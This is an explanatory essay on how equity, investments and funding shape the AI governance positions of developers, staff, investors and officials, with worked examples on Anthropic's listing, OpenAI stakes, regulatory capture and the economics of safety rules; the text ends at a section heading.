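# How financial interests of AI developers and investors influence positions on AI governance

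## What is a financial interest, and how can it shape a position on AI?

Governments are deciding how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the people who advise, lobby or campaign on the question own shares in AI companies, work for them, invest in them or receive money from them. Critics accuse companies that oppose regulation of protecting their profits, and companies that ask for regulation of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Judging these accusations requires knowing what a financial interest is, how it could change what a person says about AI, and what evidence would show that it had done so.

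Suppose an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, owns 100,000 of the company's shares. The engineer is fictional, but the circumstances are real. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 18 November 2026, and *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the combined holdings of the company's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages nearly $44 million each, though early staff presumably hold far more than recent hires. The engineer's shares were worth $11.15 million at the opening price of $111.50, and $8.83 million two days later, when the price closed at $88.30. The engineer cannot yet sell most of them. *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (MarketWatch, 2026) explains that staff and other insiders apart from the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, but lock-up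 agreements (contracts that stop insiders selling for a time after a listing) release the rest in batches over about a year. A legislator now asks the engineer whether a bill on AI safety should pass.

The engineer has a financial interest in the answer. A financial interest is anything through which a person or organisation gains or loses money from a decision, so salary, grants and contracts count as well as shares. The engineer's largest interest is equity, which is ownership of part of a company, including shares and options that staff receive as pay. If investors thought the bill made Anthropic worth 5 percent less, the engineer would be about $440,000 poorer. Before the listing, staff could reduce that exposure through a tender offer, an organised sale in which a private company's staff or early investors may sell shares to approved buyers. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that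 staff of Anthropic and of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had cashed out $14 billion. Two engineers with the same job and salary can therefore stand to lose very different amounts from the same bill, depending on how much equity they have already sold.

Whether the engineer also has a conflict of interest depends on the role in which the legislator consults them. Someone has a conflict of interest when a private interest could bias their judgement on a matter that others trust them to judge fairly, even if it does not. A shareholder who writes to a newspaper has only an interest, but an engineer who testifies as a technical expert has a conflict because other people rely on the testimony. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, treats a finding of conflict as a judgement about the situation, not the person. On this account,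 most private interests are legitimate, and policies focus on money because it is easier to measure than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more. Companies can have conflicts too. Anthropic's listing documents show who may pause the release of a model, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target.

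Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own benefit and away from the public's. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets two conditions that must both hold: the policy goes against the public interest, and industry influence produced it. It is therefore not capture if the engineer persuades a committee to repair a badly drafted test, or if legislators write a useless bill unaided. A captured law can be too weak, or strict enough to keep out new competitors, although most commentators on AI use the word "capture" only for the strict kind. Capture is hard to prove while people disagree about what the public interest is (the experts interviewed for the paper named 14 different goals for AI regulation). Companies also sometimes allege capture when it suits them.

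The bill could contain quite different things, and a shareholder need not feel the same about each:

- Transparency rules oblige companies to publish how they test and secure their models, or to report accidents.
- Mandatory testing usually applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.
- Liability rules settle who pays when an AI system causes harm.
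- Federal preemption is a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject.
- A slowdown is any deliberate limit on how fast companies train or release more capable models, up to a complete pause.

### Five routes from money to a stated position

Suppose the engineer tells the legislator that the bill should fail. The shares could have contributed to that answer in five ways, and each would leave different evidence.

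The engineer may sincerely believe it. Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge as true or fair what benefits oneself, usually without noticing. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) cites studies, many of them of doctors, in which people who said payments did not influence them were influenced anyway and came up with justifications afterwards. If this bias were at work, the engineer would give the same answer in an anonymous survey as in public. Opinions would shift after people acquired or sold shares, especially on questions where the evidence is thin, such as the chance of a catastrophe. Experimenters can test for the bias directly by randomly assigning people financial stakes.

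A selection effect could give a company's staff the same opinion without changing anyone's mind, because people who already hold that opinion are more likely to join. Someone who expects advanced AI to end in disaster may turn down the job, and a manager may prefer applicants who share the company's outlook. If worried staff resign, the remaining staff will also look more confident as a group every year, even though no individual has become more confident. Selection does not always favour opponents of regulation, since a company that advertises its concern for safety will attract people who share that concern.

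Financial interests may also keep a legislator from hearing an engineer's real opinion. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity, meaning equity he had already earned, by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the exit agreement and reported that a former employee would break it even by acknowledging that it existed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. But a threat can work even if it is never carried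 out, because the person threatened does not know that the company will relent. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help to them because it protects people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

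The dispute continues at Google DeepMind, where in November 2026 employees were contesting contract clauses that restrict criticism for life. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration among the London staff. If this kind of pressure works, we would expect people to be more critical anonymously than under their own names, and to start criticizing soon after they resign, sell their shares or are released from the contract. The pressure plainly does not silence everyone. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure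 From Within* (2026), and Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion at their own companies. Many of these people presumably own equity, so equity alone cannot determine what they say.

A company can also advocate for its financial interest deliberately, without bias or fear. It works out which version of the bill would cost it least and pays people to argue for that version, and the engineer may knowingly join in to protect their shares. The company's position on each clause should then match its interest, and change when its business does. For example, a company that started giving its models away would soon object to rules on doing so. It would also vary its arguments with the audience and spend its lobbying money on bills that affect its revenue. Wei and colleagues list means of influence that include testimony,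 donations, hiring former officials and controlling which questions reach the agenda.

Funding can tilt the debate without changing anyone's opinion. If companies pay for research on how AI speeds up drug discovery and nobody pays for research on who should bear the cost of an accident, legislators will find many experts on the first subject and few on the second, even if all of them are honest. Hagendorff and Meding measured how common industry ties were in 10,772 papers from three large machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019. In roughly 15 to 20 percent of the purely academic papers, the researchers thanked a company in the acknowledgements. Only three of the 10,772 papers contained an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. The figures predate the present boom, and while they establish that researchers seldom declared such ties, they don't show whether the ties altered any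 result. Evidence of an effect would more likely be a gap in the literature, where researchers avoided the questions most awkward for their sponsors and returned to them when the money came from somewhere else.

### Why a match between interest and opinion proves little

Suppose a survey found that people who own shares in AI companies oppose a bill to regulate AI more often than people who don't. Owning shares may have changed their views, but they may equally have held those views first. An engineer who already thought the dangers manageable would be more willing to join Anthropic and accept pay in shares. Unsold shares are especially hard to interpret, because keeping them is a bet on the company. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported in July 2026 that private trading in Anthropic's shares implied a value of $1.2 trillion, yet almost no one was willing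 to sell. People who expect fast progress and light regulation have the most reason to keep their shares, so the largest stakes would tend to end up with optimists even if wealth had no effect on opinion. The shareholding and the opinion could also have a common cause. For example, training in computer science might lead someone to a job at Anthropic and, separately, to confidence that engineers can fix whatever goes wrong.

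To tell these apart, researchers need to compare a person's opinions before and after a change in their financial stake, preferably a change they did not choose. A financial interest may also have influenced an opinion that goes against it. For example, an engineer who owns shares in an AI company may still support regulation, but the shares may have moved them from wanting a complete pause to wanting only mandatory testing.

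Even proof of influence would not settle whether the bill is a good one. If the engineer says that a test in the bill cannot detect a certain failure, other engineers can run the test, and the engineer's shares have no bearing on the result. Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Interest matters much more when the engineer offers only a judgement, such as that current models are safe enough, and the legislator cannot check it. The National Academies similarly say of medicine that people who depend on a professional's decision often cannot assess it, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done.

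An example with invented numbers shows how far the legislator should discount such a judgement. Suppose the legislator thinks the bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and the engineer would oppose a bad bill 95 percent of the time and a good bill 80 percent of the time. Opposition is then only about 1.2 times as likely if the bill is bad (0.95 divided by 0.80), so by Bayes' rule it should raise the legislator's confidence that the bill is bad from 50 percent to about 54 percent. Support is four times as likely if the bill is good (0.20 divided by 0.05), so it should raise the legislator's confidence that the bill is good from 50 percent to 80 percent. This reasoning applies only if the bill would cost the engineer money, and a rule that burdened Anthropic's competitors more than Anthropic might not.

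The legislator also has to know about the shares. Disclosure is the usual remedy, but Hagendorff and Meding cite work by Cain and colleagues in which disclosure sometimes raised trust in a biased adviser and made the adviser feel freer to exaggerate.

### Concentrated interests and a diffuse public

Even a reader who correctly discounts each party's statements for its financial interest will not hear from those who stay silent. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, explained why many do: when a benefit goes to every member of a group whether or not they helped to win it, each has a reason to leave the work to others. That reason grows with the size of the group. His dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) notes that a member who acts alone receives a tenth of the benefit in a group of ten identical members, and a millionth in a group of a million. Suppose a bill would cost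 five AI companies $1 billion between them and bring 300 million people $3 billion in benefits. Each company would save $200 million by defeating the bill and would gladly pay lobbyists to do so, while each member of the public stands to gain $10, too little to justify spending an evening reading the bill. The economist George Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, applied similar reasoning to government. Voters do not find it worthwhile to learn about a policy that costs each of them a little, whereas an industry can offer a political party votes and resources. He concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. One of his examples was the US quota on oil imports, which by his figures raised the national bill for petroleum products by at least $5 billion a year.

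According to ProMarket (2021), a University of Chicago magazine, the step in Stigler's argument where a compact group of producers prevails over scattered consumers goes back to Olson. Stigler called the link between an industry's concentration and its lobbying a plausible conjecture. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. His own tests gave mixed results. In the early 1930s, American states allowed heavier trucks where many farmers owned trucks and where railways had less to fear from trucks because their hauls were longer, much as the theory predicts. But when he tried to explain the dates at which states began to license various occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the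 article's weaknesses and gives its famous thesis as the main example.

Olson took a more guarded view. He thought single industries had disproportionate power over matters specific to them, such as tariffs and tax loopholes, but that business as a whole did not, because it faces organised labour and other large groups on questions that divide a nation. A handful of frontier developers fits his description of a group small enough to organise. By the same reasoning, their advantage in influencing an AI safety bill would shrink once unions, churches or other large organisations took up the issue.

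## Who owns stakes in AI, and how large are they?

Olson's argument depends on how many people share a gain or a loss. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the owners range from individuals with more than $20 billion at stake to pension savers with a few dollars. Outsiders know most about Anthropic's owners because the company had to describe them before its stock-market listing. Its registration took effect on 18 November and trading began the next day, with investors paying $93.5 billion for shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The shares closed that day at $97.17, making the company worth $1.27 trillion, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). A private funding round in May had valued it at $965 billion.

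OpenAI remains private but is about as large. In November, it reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Deutscher, 2026). It has delayed its IPO and now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026).

### Founders and staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders each kept between 237 million and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion per person the day after the listing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). Each one-dollar change in the share price raises or lowers a founder's wealth by about $240 million. Each founder sold roughly 3.4 million shares in the offering for about $280 million, or 1.4 percent of the holding. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The pledge is not legally binding, and a founder who honoured it in full at that price would still keep about $4 billion.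 Benjamin Mann has also been at the company since it began, but he does not appear in the filing's ownership table, so outsiders don't know what he owns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*).

Control of Anthropic is partly separate from financial ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share, held by a company that the founders own. The share carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but no claim on profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are supposed to be "financially disinterested" people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and both groups stand to gain or lose a great deal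 as the share price changes.

The largest known personal stake in OpenAI belongs to Greg Brockman, its co-founder and president. He disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion during a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, according to a Reuters report cited by the House Oversight Committee (2026). In September, *Chi è Greg Brockman*, an article in the Italian edition of Forbes, put his whole fortune at $25.5 billion (Park, 2026). The trial arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who now runs a rival developer. Musk alleged that Altman and other leaders had obtained his donations for a nonprofit and then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. OpenAI and Microsoft, also a defendant, replied that Musk had supported the conversion and wanted control for himself.

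Anthropic's staff collectively own more than its founders. Cameron found in the registration forms that staff held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion units of other equity pay. At the $83 offering price, the options were worth about $144 billion after subtracting the purchase price, and the other units about $91 billion. The total is close to the figure Compton reported, but it is unevenly spread. Hill.com estimated that up to 2,800 staff hold more than $10 million each and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million each. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that employees could sell a tenth of their shares on the first day.

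OpenAI's shares are not publicly traded, so its staff have relied on tender offers to sell theirs. They sold $1.5 billion of shares in 2024 and $6.6 billion in October 2025. In August 2026 they sold another $7 billion at a company valuation of $852 billion, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI bought these shares itself, whereas outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank had bought the earlier ones. Former employees also sold shares, so leaving OpenAI does not necessarily end a person's financial interest in it. In an offer earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors reportedly wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing.

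### Sam Altman's investments outside OpenAI

Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, but financial disclosures in the Musk case showed that he holds more than $2 billion in companies that do business with it, according to GeekWire. Most of that is in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity by nuclear fusion. Altman confirmed in court that he owns about a third of Helion, a stake worth roughly $1.65 billion in late 2025. He became Helion's chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million of his own money in 2021.

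OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and Altman has said that "a huge percentage" of his time goes into securing energy and computing power. In 2024, OpenAI and Helion made an agreement that gave OpenAI the chance to buy power later. They made a second agreement in March 2026, the month Altman left Helion's board. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. Altman's stake of about a third would have been worth about $11.7 billion at that valuation, so the investment could have added some $10 billion to the stake's paper value. Some OpenAI employees reportedly stayed out of the internal chat channel about the investment because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

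Musk's lawyer also asked Altman about Reddit. Altman held a significant stake in the company when he helped negotiate its $200 million data deal with OpenAI. He answered that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board had asked him to take part because he knew the most about it. The Wall Street Journal reported that he also approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker he had invested in through his family office, about working with OpenAI on data centres in space.

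On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether people use nonprofits' money to inflate the value of companies in which executives hold an interest. He asked for one of OpenAI's legal officers to give a briefing by 22 May on the audit committee that OpenAI's board created after it briefly dismissed Altman in 2023. He also requested documents since 2015 on that audit committee and on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* incorrectly described the letter as a demand that Altman testify. Six Republican attorneys general, from Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, separately urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to investigate.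 They argued that stock indexes would quickly add OpenAI after a listing, so pension funds and small investors would automatically own it and bear any losses from self-dealing.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended Altman in court as "transparent" and said Altman had recused himself from the Helion discussions. Altman testified that his recusal covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Critics can fairly object that this leaves out a lot, because someone who proposes a deal, or who works on how much power the company needs, has influenced the outcome before he withdraws from the vote. In Altman's favour, a board that knows about an interest can reject the proposal, and OpenAI had not bought any power from Helion by the time he testified. Asking only whether Altman owned OpenAI shares would not have revealed any of this, including his personal interest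 in data centres needing more electricity.

### Venture funds and large technology companies

Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors. No venture firm owns over 5 percent, but even a small percentage of a trillion-dollar company is a large sum. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the investment firm Iconiq has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and holds a stake worth over $26 billion. Venture firms mostly invest other people's money and keep part of the profit, often a fifth. At that rate, a $20 billion gain would give a firm's partners $4 billion to divide.

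Anthropic's biggest outside shareholders are Amazon and Google, which also sell it computing power. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), a newsletter article that takes its figures from the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owns 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. Together these stakes were worth about $316 billion on the day after the listing, more than twice the founders' combined $142 billion. Amazon also still holds notes, a kind of loan that it can exchange for shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) calculated that exchanging all of them would raise Amazon's stake to 23.8 percent.

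Some of these companies have invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27 percent and its nonprofit foundation's at about 26 percent, though later funding rounds will have diluted both. Microsoft then bought Anthropic shares at the listing. Amazon has completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and owns 5 percent of it, according to a headline linked from *IPO前再套现*, an article by the journalist 李. An investor in both companies has less reason than a founder to care which one wins and more reason to care whether the whole industry grows.

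### Circular stakes

A stake is circular when a supplier invests in a developer that then buys the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, and the developer spends that money on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The developer now has the chips, and the chipmaker has its $10 billion back, which it reports as sales. The chipmaker has therefore acquired $10 billion of shares for the $4 billion it spent making the chips.

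Anthropic's listing contained several arrangements of this kind. Seven companies bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners, which belongs to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Five of them already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, by Zinner's count. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as its chips reached agreed milestones for delivery and deployment, and it paid half of that at the listing. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers financing to help Anthropic pay the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. The money flowing the other way is much larger. Zinner put Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.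 (Mowshowitz read the October filing as showing about $800 billion for computing, and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in leases.)

A rule that slowed Anthropic down would therefore reduce both these suppliers' orders and the value of their shares. Circular stakes also cast doubt on valuations, since a supplier may accept a high share price in return for orders. There is less reason to doubt the price in Anthropic's listing, because the suppliers paid the same $83 per share as everyone else and provided only about 22 percent of the money. Anthropic also has many paying customers, with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

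The suppliers' shares carry no vote on general matters. But their contracts give them some leverage by setting when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

### The public

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its offering for individual investors. That amounts to at most about $19 billion. Far more people have a stake they never chose, because their pension or index fund owns Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia or Google's parent company, Alphabet.

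A saver with $100,000 in a fund that keeps 1 percent of its assets in Anthropic would lose $50 if a bill cut Anthropic's value by 5 percent. The engineer with 100,000 shares would lose about $440,000, and each founder about $1 billion. The saver might easily gain more than $50 from the same bill as a worker or a consumer. But the managers of a large pension fund, who may look after a million such savers, would see a loss of $50 million.

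### Officials who hold AI investments

US law bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their finances, unless they receive a waiver stating that their stake is too small to affect the integrity of their work. The best-known recipient in AI policy is David Sacks, co-founder of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, who became President Trump's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. He was a special government employee, a status for temporary experts who may work up to 130 days a year and keep their outside jobs. The White House gave him one waiver for cryptocurrency and another for AI. The cryptocurrency waiver stated that he and his firm had sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency investments, at least $85 million of which was his own.

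In November 2025 The New York Times, in *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The count is a crude measure, because many software companies now describe themselves as AI companies and a stake in one of them may be tiny. But the filings did not give the value of his remaining investments, so nobody outside could produce a better measure. Sacks rejected the article, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money. Even if that is right, it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a waiver permits someone to work despite a conflict of interest without removing the conflict.

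Sacks left the post in March 2026 after using up his 130 days and became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which can only advise. Its members include Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg, who both have far more money in AI than Sacks disclosed.

### How far to trust the figures

Most of these values come from multiplying a number of shares by a price, and either number can be misleading. When a private company raises money, investors buy a small part of it, and others then use their price to value the whole company. In May and June 2026, Anthropic sold the equivalent of 776 million shares at $58.90 each, which was less than 5 percent of the company. Lichtenberg calls such a price only a rough guide, partly because these investors received preferred shares, which carry rights that the common shares held by founders and staff do not.

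The price also depends on bargaining. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that in September 2026 investors offered to value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI later lowered its target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected. A month before those talks, OpenAI had bought its employees' shares at a valuation of $852 billion. If Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion was calculated at that valuation, it would be worth about $44 billion at $1.25 trillion, before any dilution.

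Anthropic's public investors paid 41 percent more per share than its private investors had paid in the spring, so private valuations are not always too high. The public price has also been unstable. It fell enough between the first trade and the end of the next day to cut the value of each founder's holding by more than $5 billion.

The roughly 13.1 billion shares that existed on the first day of trading were worth $1.27 trillion at that day's closing price. Lichtenberg's estimate of 16.9 billion shares also includes options and notes that holders could still turn into shares, which brings the value to more than $1.6 trillion. The founders together own nearly 13 percent of the shares on the first count and about 10 percent on the second.

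Most of the known individual holdings are public only because their owners had to disclose them. Anthropic's founders did so to list the company, Brockman and Altman in a lawsuit, and Sacks when he took a government post. OpenAI filed its listing documents confidentially in June 2026, according to 李, so the stakes of most of its executives and staff remain unknown. Outsiders also cannot see how many shares a particular engineer has sold, or whose money the venture funds are investing. Researchers who want to compare people's opinions on AI with their holdings will usually have to ask those people what they own.

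## What policies would self-interest alone lead an owner to favour?

A bill that costs Anthropic money may not lower the company's value, because it may cost competitors more. Owners who care only about money can therefore disagree about regulation, and some have reason to ask for it.

### How a costly rule can pay

Suppose ten AI companies share a market worth 1,000 a year, and a legislator proposes that they all test their models before release. Testing delays some products, which shrinks the market to 960, and it costs each company 5. The leader has 30 percent of the market and a small rival has 5 percent. The small rival struggles to hire testers and releases its models late, so its share falls to 4 percent while the leader's rises to 33 percent. A chip supplier earns a tenth of whatever the whole market brings in. Ignoring every cost except the tests, the owners' annual income changes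 as follows:

| Who | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, if its share rises to 33% | 300 | 311.8 | +3.9% |
| Leader, if its share stays at 30% | 300 | 283 | −5.7% |
| Small rival, whose share falls to 4% | 50 | 33.4 | −33.2% |
| Supplier | 100 | 96 | −4% |
| Investor who owns a tenth of all ten companies | 100 | 91 | −9% |

The leader should support the rule, because 33 percent of 960 is 316.8, which is still more than 300 after subtracting 5 for the tests. The small rival should oppose it, because the tests alone would take 10 percent of its original income, compared with less than 2 percent of the leader's. The supplier earns the same whichever company makes the sale, so it should oppose anything that shrinks the market. Even if it owned 5 percent of the leader, its share of the leader's gain would offset only 0.6 of the 4 it lost. The investor who owns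 part of every company should also oppose the rule, because one company's gain in market share is another's loss.

If the leader gains no market share and stays at 30 percent, it instead loses 17 under the rule. It needs about 31.8 percent of the smaller market to break even (305 divided by 960). Nobody can measure that difference of 1.8 percentage points before the rule takes effect, so when the leader endorses the rule, outsiders cannot tell whether it expects to profit or is willing to lose 17 for the sake of safety.

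Supporting a rule because it burdens competitors more than oneself is a form of what economists call raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large company cuts its prices to drive rivals out and loses money faster than they do. A company that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if every rival survives, because rivals with higher costs sell less. It may also spend little. In one of the paper's examples, a mandatory product standard shuts out rivals and costs the leading company almost nothing. In another, an industry-wide wage agreement hurts small companies that rely on labour more than large ones that rely on machines.

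The strategy doesn't always work. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a dominant company facing many small rivals is sure to profit from a rule that raises the price it can charge by more than it raises its own average cost. The price rises most when customers have few alternatives. If customers could switch to a free AI model downloaded from abroad, the leader might pay for the tests and gain very little.

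Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on costs that grow with output. Testing an AI model, however, costs about the same no matter how many people use it. A fixed cost gives a surviving rival no reason to sell less, but it may lead a small company to leave the market or never enter. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) makes this argument about AI and warns that developers may lobby for safety standards or limits on computing power to keep newcomers out.

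Legislators can exempt small companies from testing requirements. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval of frontier models, calls the worry about burdening smaller firms "a shallow challenge" because such burdens are easy to relieve. But if an exemption let small rivals keep their customers, a leading company would have less reason to support the rule. Its response to a proposed exemption is therefore better evidence of its motives than its support for testing in general, although a company that sincerely feared small developers' models might also oppose the exemption.

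### Bootleggers and Baptists

A company that wants a rule to increase its profits may find allies who want it on moral grounds. The economist Bruce Yandle named this pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of American laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day.

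Yandle developed the idea after reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s. To his surprise, industry representatives sometimes feared that he would succeed in removing costly rules. He concluded that companies want protection from competition and new technology, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while seeming to serve only the public. In his oldest example, London's weavers obtained a clause in the thirteenth-century Magna Carta that required all cloth in the kingdom to match the London standard.

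The fact that some supporters of a rule profit from it does not prove regulatory capture. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drinking even though they enriched bootleggers, who would have profited just as much if the Baptists had won without their help. The founder of an AI company may be both Baptist and bootlegger, honestly fearing the technology while owning shares that a safety rule would make more valuable. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his own theory "perhaps novel but crude".

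Companies can stop supporting a rule when their business changes. For example, regulation protected AT&T's telephone monopoly but also kept the company out of newer fields that had become more profitable. Yandle thought this had weakened the demand for the monopoly.

### What is a delay worth to someone it might save?

An AI catastrophe could kill the people who own AI companies, so even a selfish owner might accept a financial loss to reduce the danger. Suppose an engineer has shares worth $10 million, and a law that delays the most advanced models would cut their value by 20 percent, or $2 million. If the engineer were purely selfish, they would favour the law only if the reduction in their own risk of death was worth more than $2 million to them.

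US agencies compare money with risks of death using the value of a statistical life. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million. At that figure, a delay that costs the engineer $2 million is worthwhile to them only if it cuts their own risk of death by at least about 14 percentage points (2 / 14.2 = 0.14), for example from 20 percent to 6 percent. The US health department's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives estimates from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, which would require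 a cut of about 30 points at the lowest estimate and 9 points at the highest.

Someone with little money in AI would accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk. If a saver has $1,000 of Anthropic shares in a pension fund, the same 20 percent fall costs $200, and the delay is worth it if it cuts the saver's risk of death by 1 in 71,000. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the same method to society as a whole. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the paper's scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight on future generations.

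But the 14 points are probably far too many for the engineer. Agencies use the value of a statistical life for risks of up to about 1 in 1,000 a year, and the EPA warns that the figure is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. Few people who already had $8 million would accept a one in seven chance of dying for another $2 million.

Rich people can pay more for safety, so Kearsley's estimates assume that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. If the engineer earns ten times the average, the value becomes about $141 million and the required cut in the risk of death falls to 1.4 percentage points. The standard figure gives impossible answers for the very rich. A founder with $20 billion of shares would lose $4 billion, so the law would have to reduce the founder's risk of death by about 28,000 percentage points, far more than the maximum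 of 100.

A better approach is to ask how much worse life would be with less money. If losing the $2 million made the rest of the engineer's life 1 percent worse, a cut in risk of about 1 percentage point would make up for it. A founder left with $16 billion might be almost no worse off. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, a summary of another model by Jones, describes versions in which the benefit a person gets from consumption has a ceiling. On that view, founders have a weaker selfish reason to gamble with their lives than the size of their stakes suggests.

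The calculation also leaves out other people's lives. A catastrophe that killed the engineer might well kill the engineer's partner and two children. If the engineer valued each of those three lives as highly as their own, the required cut would fall from 14 points to 3.5. The EPA notes that people are often willing to pay more to reduce a risk when others benefit too, but this goes beyond narrow self-interest.

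But a delay might also postpone medical treatments that would have kept the engineer alive, so only the net change in their risk of death counts. The benefit also depends on the engineer's beliefs. If they think AI has a 2 percent chance of killing them, no law could lower that risk by 14 percentage points, though one could lower it by 1.

### Diversified shareholders

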